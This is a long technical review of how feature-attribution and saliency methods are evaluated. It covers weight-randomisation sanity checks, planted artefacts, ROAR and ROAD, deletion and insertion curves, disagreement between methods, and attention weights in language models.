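Researchers can test an attribution method by building a dataset or model whose correct attributions they know in advance, then scoring the method against those attributions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that ordinary data rarely allow this, because nobody knows beforehand which features a trained model will use.

### Scrambling the weights

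In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They also noticed that an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, produces images that resemble some heatmaps. A plausible heatmap may therefore contain little information about the network.

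"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. At each stage, the paper compared the new heatmap with the original, using the rank correlation between their pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look.

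The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because it hardly changed. It works like the gradient method but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

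For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high without them, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. This is because, with a black baseline, each attribution is the pixel's own value times an average gradient, so the image appears in the attributions whatever the weights are.

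In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and GradCAM heatmaps changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of the digit.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and an untrained one may too. Their heatmaps may therefore look alike and both be correct.

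They therefore designed tasks for which the correct heatmap would differ from an untrained network's. In one, some of the digit pictures also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, appeared beside one from a second group, such as a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. On both tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and the untrained networks' heatmaps looked different.

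Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the weights, at least for some tasks. But the evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The finding is also little help when each picture contains one central object, because the heatmap may then look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Guided Backpropagation did badly in the scrambling test, but it beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the fall in the network's output. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) traced this contradiction to two problems with scrambling.

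One is the similarity measure. SSIM compares two heatmaps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned random noise would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps their scores.

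The other problem is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful heatmap should not change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful heatmap leaves the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit through random, normally distributed weights, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem in the paper implies that the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Scrambling a single layer of a ResNet-34 left the class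 scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to the model's weights, but they would use the weight-scrambling test only as a pass-or-fail check, never to rank the methods that pass. Recent work treats the test similarly. In their 2026 reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report at least one test that scrambles either the weights or the labels. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, applies the weight test to three forecasts with five random seeds and describes passing it as necessary but not sufficient for scientific validity.

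### Planting a feature the model has to use

A stricter test needs a feature that the model certainly uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an early benchmark of images and models with features of known relative importance. Yang found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

A model may not use a planted feature, even if that feature predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds each had their own type of background. A network trained on it could classify accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so the claim that the right heatmap covers only the background was wrong.

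They weaken the original signal by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise, then plant an artefact that matches the new label. Without the artefact, a classifier's expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. When r = 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the new label. If a classifier then gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the artefact, because the chance of guessing that well is below 1 in 10⁴³.

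Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with an artefact in the photographs of one class. The artefact was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks reached over 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the absolute attribution should fall in the region that the artefact could alter. SHAP did best, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have placed 40% there.

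SHAP's success also depended on the artefact. Its attribution to watermarks rose with the network's accuracy during training and with the watermark's size. Other combinations of method and artefact showed weak or noisy trends. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, although its absence was equally good evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues note that people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see, and even SHAP became less reliable on these.

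A score of 100% may be too much to expect, though. High accuracy proves that the artefact decides the class, but other pixels may still move the network's output slightly without changing the class. The measure also adds up tiny attributions over about 50,000 pixels. If a watermark covers 1% of an image and each of its pixels has 20 times the attribution of a pixel elsewhere, the score is only 17%, even though anyone looking at the heatmap would notice the watermark. By the same arithmetic, SHAP's average score would result if pixels in the altered region had about three times the attribution of those outside it.

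Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network they tested uses attention, which gives each word a weight that some researchers read as an attribution. Because the labels were random, the network must have used the articles to classify over 97% of reviews correctly. Yet the articles, which were 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention, and an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs.

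Models that select a few words and classify from those words alone did much better, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of a review predicted the label, these models sometimes also selected articles from the other half. A reader would wrongly conclude that those articles had affected the decision.

### Spurious features nobody suspects

In these experiments the researchers knew which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can alert a user who does not already suspect a particular artefact. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the artefact,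 they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if this switched the prediction to the artefact's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

They then measured the SSIM between pairs of heatmaps. For the hand X-rays with a tag, the averages were:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
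|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The high scores in the first row mean that every method highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. The scores in the second row are not much lower, so the methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. For the gradient on dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps resembled the tag alone slightly more (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. When the artefact was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even if the user knew about the blur.

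The third row concerns a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing in the heatmaps would alert this user. The score of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation supports that conclusion, but the other three scores count as weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so those heatmaps did differ. The difference still may not help in practice, because the user has no normal model for comparison and two normal models trained separately would also produce somewhat different heatmaps.

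They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who did not know about possible artefacts gave the spurious models a median rating of 3 when shown SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 when shown no explanation. The heatmaps made them more cautious, but they did not reject the models. Telling participants about possible artefacts left both medians unchanged.

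Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that SSIM obscures what heatmaps contain. In an artificial example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the table's first row, almost as high as the score of 1 for perfect heatmaps. As an alternative, they trained a classifier to take the user's place and judge, from one Integrated Gradients heatmap at a time, whether the heatmap came from a spurious model.

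For each artefact (a square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of images and at least 98% on the other. On the second set, it did equally well with artefact-free images from classes that had never had an artefact, although a person could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for those images.

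Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a spurious feature that people miss. But the classifier had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the artefact it had to detect, and a user who faces an unsuspected artefact has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues leave how to extract this information to future research.

### Additive models

A planted feature shows where an attribution should fall but not how large it should be. An additive model, which sums a separate term for each feature, can also show the size. In f = x₁² + 3x₂, for example, x₁ contributes x₁² and x₂ contributes 3x₂.

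*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared attributions with the terms that a model adds together to make its prediction, using 2,000 randomly generated formulas and models trained on four real datasets. It measured error as the cosine distance between the two lists of contributions, which is 0 if the proportions match exactly and 1 if the lists are unrelated. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 for models of house prices, reoffending and credit risk, and 0.049 for handwritten digits. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On the generated formulas, every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

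These results favour SHAP partly because of how the test defines a correct answer. For a model without interactions, each term minus its average is the marginal Shapley value. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features by design, so its errors of 0.11 to 0.21 are less surprising than Carmichael and Scheirer find them. For LIME, they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. If f = x² and x = 3, a very narrow LIME fit has the correct slope of 6 but fails the test, because its "contribution" is 18 and the true term is 9.

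An attribution method gives one number per feature, but an interaction term such as 2ab involves two features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group terms that share features and compare only each group's totals. In the earlier example, f = 4a + 2ab, both terms contain a, so the whole model forms one group. SHAP's attributions to a and b have the right total, so they pass the test, but so would any other split with the same total.

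Exact marginal Shapley values would always match these totals, so SHAP's growing error on complicated formulas should come from its approximations, not the Shapley formula itself. Carmichael and Scheirer expect the methods to do worse on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. Their expectation is reasonable, but their test could not confirm it, because when every feature interacts with every other, only one group remains and the test checks only completeness.

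### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, a preprint, suggest that attribution methods may work backwards from the output to features that merely correlate with it. They call this explanatory inversion and measure it with a score that combines two quantities. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the feature changes. F is higher when the attributions fall on features whose removal changes the output a lot. The inversion score is

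IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

To provoke inversion, researchers trained models on normal data and added a misleading feature only at test time. The models included random forests, given a number correlated with the target; a network that told circles from squares, given a bright pixel in the corner; and a small language model that detected the words "apple" and "banana", given the word "peach". The inversion score rose for all 15 combinations of model and method, which covered SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (hiding one feature at a time). For SHAP on a random forest, it rose from 24% to 38%.

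The inversion score is seriously flawed because it can be high even when the attribution is exactly right. In a linear model, changing a feature changes its SHAP value and the output by the same amount, so R is 1, its worst value, and the score is at least 71%. The preprint is also inconsistent, since its definition of R associates a higher R with less inversion, but the formula counts a higher R as more inversion.

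Adding the feature after training also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. A network trained on images without a bright corner pixel may still change its output when one is added, and an attribution to the pixel would then be correct. The tests on tabular data are more informative because they also compare attributions with the known important features. In those tests, the misleading number modestly lowered the attributions' similarity to the right answer, from 86–91% to 81–87%.

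The proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, changes each feature slightly without changing the prediction and recalculates the attributions. If a feature's attribution a moves by δ on average, its new attribution is a / (1 + λδ), where the user chooses λ. Tan and colleagues report that this reduces the effect of the misleading feature on the inversion score by 1.8 percentage points on average, although the effect grew in 4 of the 15 combinations. The eight tabular tests with the misleading number are better evidence, because the remedy brought the attributions 2 to 7 points closer to the right answer in all of them. The remedy cannot correct an attribution that is wrong but stable, because δ is then zero.

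### Benchmarks since 2025

Several recent benchmarks construct their data so that the correct attributions are known. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a distinctive pattern to part of a time series and records its position. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that the background carries no information about the class. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features, of which five or six affect the label, and calculates the correct attributions from the formula that generates the labels.

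These answers are right for a trained network only if it has learned the intended rule. The networks in *AGOP-IxG* classified between 84% and 92% of test cases correctly, so they had not learned it perfectly. The benchmark scores only the correctly classified cases, but a network can classify a case correctly without using the intended rule, for example by relying on a feature that is correlated with the intended one.

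*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing synthetic data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, so the right attribution follows from the network itself. This makes it the strongest of these designs for testing whether a method handles a particular type of interaction, but also less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023), an earlier benchmark built on fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive beside real datasets and networks, and recommends them as a laboratory check before deployment.

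The scoring can also be too lenient. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), earlier benchmarks often define importance for a whole dataset instead of for each case, or score where an attribution falls but not how large it is. A heatmap can pass the second kind of test even if it gives two equally important regions very different weights.

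Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to examine a model, by training other models that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. If the method misses a planted watermark, there is good reason not to rely on it to find real ones. Success is evidence only about similar artefacts in similar networks. A planted artefact is usually a single strong signal in a known place, while a network trained on ordinary X-rays may combine many weak signals, such as the type of scanner, the patient's position and the disease itself.

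## Tests that remove or alter features

Without a planted feature, researchers have no correct attributions to compare a method's results with. Most automatic tests of faithfulness therefore remove the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's output falls. The output should fall sharply if the model relied on those features. In the literature review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of explainability papers claimed to test faithfulness in some way, so much of the field's evidence depends on whether such tests work.

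### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned the idea into two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words with the highest attributions. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.40 when the words ranked highest by the attribution method are removed, and to 0.85 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Both scores are good, because removing the words changes the prediction substantially and keeping only those words nearly reproduces it.

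A good attribution can still score poorly. If the review calls the film "dreadful" in the first line and "unwatchable" in the last, either word may be enough for a negative prediction, as with the bank that accepts either of two features. Removing only "dreadful" then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the word's comprehensiveness is zero even though it is sufficient on its own.

The scores also depend on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and ran random rankings for comparison. For film reviews, they obtained these results:

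| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with words people marked (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness scores but barely beat a random ranking at picking the words that people had marked as evidence. Attention matched those words best of the three methods but scored lowest on comprehensiveness. The two faithfulness scores also rank the gradient and attention differently. The gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, here and on four of the other six datasets, though the gap in sufficiency is never more than 0.015. DeYoung and colleagues said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

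### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gradually removed pixels from images, starting with those with the highest attribution, and plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better. Suppose an image has four equal patches. If removing them one by one takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.26. An order that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 has an area of 0.56, so it is a worse ranking. The insertion test starts with a featureless or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

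Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that needed no human judgement, because a faithful heatmap may cover background that a person would not mark. They called deletion and insertion "causal metrics", and removing a pixel does intervene on the model's input. But an image cannot have a missing pixel, so the tester has to replace it with grey, black or a blur, and the test measures the effect of that replacement.

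They chose a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They used a blur for insertion because the classifier may classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Their stated aim in deletion was to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", but a fill chosen for that purpose may lower the output for reasons largely unrelated to the information removed.

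### When the altered input is the problem

The main objection to these tests is that altering an input can make it unlike the training data. When parts of a photograph are greyed out, for example, the output of a network trained on ordinary photographs may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network, trained only on intact photographs, could not use it.

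Comparing a method with a random ranking controls for the damage caused by removing pixels only if both rankings distort the images equally. Removing scattered dots leaves a very different picture from removing one solid patch, and the network's output may change more in one case than the other, regardless of what the removed pixels contained. A method could therefore beat the random ranking without having found the pixels that matter to the network's prediction.

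### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining so that the altered images would no longer be unfamiliar to the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks have seen such replacements in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The team applied ROAR to 18 versions of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting and over a thousand in total.

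The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad, which takes the mean of noisy gradients, did not help, but two variants that take their average square or variance did far better than random. Part of the failure may come from how the test ranked the pixels. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions of the three basic methods before ranking them, which mainly moves strongly negative pixels up the list, all three did slightly better than random.

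The usual objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the attributions describe. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures a series of new models, so it mainly indicates which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop because other features carry the same information, they said, a sudden fall when more pixels are removed would reveal the redundancy.

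Removing features and retraining can show that two features are redundant, but not which one the original model used. Suppose a model uses the state of a switch and does not use the state of the lamp it controls. A correct attribution ranks the switch first. If the switch is removed, the retrained model uses the lamp instead, with no loss of accuracy. An incorrect attribution that ranks the lamp first gets the same score, because accuracy falls only when both features are removed.

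In their check of ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data, Hooker and colleagues also conflated the features a model uses with the features that carry information about the label. They generated 16 features, of which four were informative, and ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, removing the 12 "uninformative" features quickly damaged a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed too. They took the difference as evidence for retraining. But every feature also contains a share of one large random disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 features to subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the 12, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR showed that a retrained model could maintain its accuracy without them.

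### Clues in the shape of the hole

Retraining can also let the network learn from the removal itself. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the test blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. A retrained network can then identify the class from which side is blank. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives a correct heatmap a bad score.

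This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the shapes of the holes alone. With holes cut according to one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The finding puts ROAR's most quoted result in doubt. Holes cut along a heatmap may give a strong clue to the class, which random holes do not, so a heatmap can do worse than random because it is related to the class.

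Their fix, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting those directly beside it twice as much as the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They then compared eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, by removing the most important pixels first, which should reduce accuracy quickly, and by removing the least important first, which should preserve it. With a constant fill and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods (a correlation of −0.01). Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came last of four variants in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

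The new fill also made retraining nearly redundant. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Skipping the retraining cut the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Two tests can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved ROAR scores. They traced the gain to ROAR giving better scores to blurry masks, and found the same pattern in ROAD. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing its own heatmaps raised their ROAR performance to about the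 level of GradCAM, whose maps are already smooth. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels affects a network's output little, while removing a solid patch can hide a whole object.

In ROAR's defence, smoothing may make a heatmap more accurate even though it adds no information, just as averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours can bring it closer to the truth. The experiments do not rule this out. Even so, a better ROAR score does not by itself show that a heatmap contains more information about the model, which is Song and colleagues' main point.

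### Different scores, different winners

Someone who wants to know which attribution method is most faithful can get opposite answers from insertion and deletion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these averages for ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
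| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

The three methods that score whole regions of a picture, RISE, XRAI and LIME, rank highest on insertion and lowest on deletion (LIME ties with SmoothGrad on insertion). Scores vary a lot from image to image, so small gaps mean little, but the overall reversal has a plausible explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that insertion starts from a picture far from the original, where a spread-out heatmap helps by restoring plenty of context, while deletion starts from the original and favours a sharp heatmap that hits the most sensitive spots. The paper, whose own method leads on deletion, prefers that test because at least its early steps stay close to a real photograph.

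Results depend on the fill, meaning whatever replaces the removed pixels, as well as on the direction. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from examples and theory, that the ranking of methods under both tests is highly sensitive to this choice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) responds by running its evaluation of 1,000 images with two kinds of fill and measuring how much the scores change between them. This is a sensible minimum, because a method whose advantage reverses when the fill changes has not been shown to describe the model better.

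### Methods that resemble the test

A method can also score well because it alters the input in the same way as the test. RISE blacks out random parts of an image thousands of times, then computes each pixel's importance by averaging the model's output over the copies where that pixel is visible. The 2021 benchmark also tested deletion by blacking out pixels. LIME, which scored well in ERASER, deletes words just as ERASER does. These scores may be justified, since both methods do measure how the model responds to deletion. But if the model responds mainly because the text has become ungrammatical, LIME's attributions will reflect that response and still score well on the test.

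*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) acknowledges that Value Zeroing should, in theory, be unbeatable on a deletion test that measures changes in probability, because it scores each feature by how much zeroing it changes the prediction. The paper instead measures how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage.

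The theoretical claim is slightly too strong, because the effect of removing one feature does not determine the effect of removing several. Suppose the output is 0.7 if either a or b is present, plus 0.2 if c is present. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, so Value Zeroing ranks c first, and removing features in its order takes the output from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.7 and 0. Removing a and b first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which has a smaller area under the curve. On models with few such interactions, the resemblance still gives the method a large advantage.

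Completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output, can play the same role. Sarpong and Commey list several inequivalent measures of faithfulness, including a score for how closely attributions meet this requirement. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values meet it by construction, so the score cannot distinguish a good use of either method from a bad one.

Recent work optimises the test scores directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* ranks features by optimising the area under the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable for a user who wants to know which pixels to keep or remove to change the output, because the curves measure exactly that. For anyone else, the score is no longer independent evidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but to examine the measure, and then looks at the computation inside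 the network that produces the score. A high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to make the network confident along one particular sequence of altered images. It doesn't establish that the network uses the same internal computation on the intact image, and testing that requires intervening on the network's components.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that scrambling, removal and retraining tests measure different aspects of faithfulness and that no single test measures all of them, so a method may pass some tests and fail others.

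### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Users without a reliable test may run several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. Almost all the interviewees ignored differences in the attribution values, which they considered incomparable between methods, and compared the top features, their order and their signs.

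Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement based on these concerns and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large patches very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were uncorrelated (0.001).

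Some of the measures overstate how much the methods agree. One is the fraction of the top five features that two methods share, but with only seven features to choose from, two random lists share 71% on average. The measures that take order or sign into account are more informative, and they showed more disagreement.

Methods tended to disagree at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models cause the methods to err in different ways. Their results also point to a second cause, which is that the methods measure different quantities. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, and they consistently agreed with each other. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input measure contributions, and they also agreed with each other, but the two pairs disagreed. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5) with a baseline of zeros,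 the gradient gives 3 and 1, while Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 5. These rank the features in opposite orders, though both are correct. Practitioners would therefore see less disagreement if they first decided which quantity they needed.

Few people seem to have a principled way to choose between attribution methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of charts explaining a model that predicts reoffending. Participants saw some disagreement in 96% of cases, but the researchers had picked the pairs to show a range of agreement, so this figure doesn't show how often methods disagree in practice. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They clearly favoured Kernel SHAP, choosing it in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared.

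Convenience and popularity still influenced the choice of explanation method in 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about their reasons for choosing a method. Ease of use or good documentation was mentioned by 52.9%, popularity by 47.1%, and rigorous research behind the method by 29.4%. The sample is small, and respondents could give several reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model by making agreement between attribution methods part of the training objective, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to allow. This may spare users some confusion, but it cannot help with a model already in use, and two methods can agree on a wrong answer. Training can make a slope and a contribution rank features the same way only by steering the model towards functions for which the two rankings happen to match.

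## Attributions in language models checked by intervention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. A feature in such a model can be a token or a longer passage, such as a sentence in a document the user supplies. It can also be a concept, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, or an internal unit, such as one number in a layer's activations (the vectors the layer computes for a given text). Researchers have not agreed on the best internal unit, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for analyzing the internals of language models, lets entrants choose their own.

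All of these features allow interventions. An investigator can delete a sentence, ask a person to rewrite a review so that it describes the food as worse, or overwrite an activation and let the later layers recompute. The investigator can then measure the change in the output and compare it with the feature's attribution. Deletion scores use the same idea, but deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the training data. A rewritten review is still ordinary text, and an activation copied from a run on another text is at least a value that the model produces.

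### Attention weights

In the 2010s, many language systems had an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. The layer gives each word a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the output depends on the weighted average of the words' vectors. Researchers often presented these weights as a heatmap of the words responsible for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output when one word is left out. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the change in output. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were around 0.1.

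They then changed the weights and kept the rest of the network as it was. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but very different weights that emphasized "was" gave the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words decided the label and shuffling the weights changed the output a lot.

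This is probably because, as Jain and Wallace suggest, a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention. If every word's vector already reflects that the review is negative, almost any weighted average of the vectors will too. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with the gradient on film reviews was about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately, so no single model had produced them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

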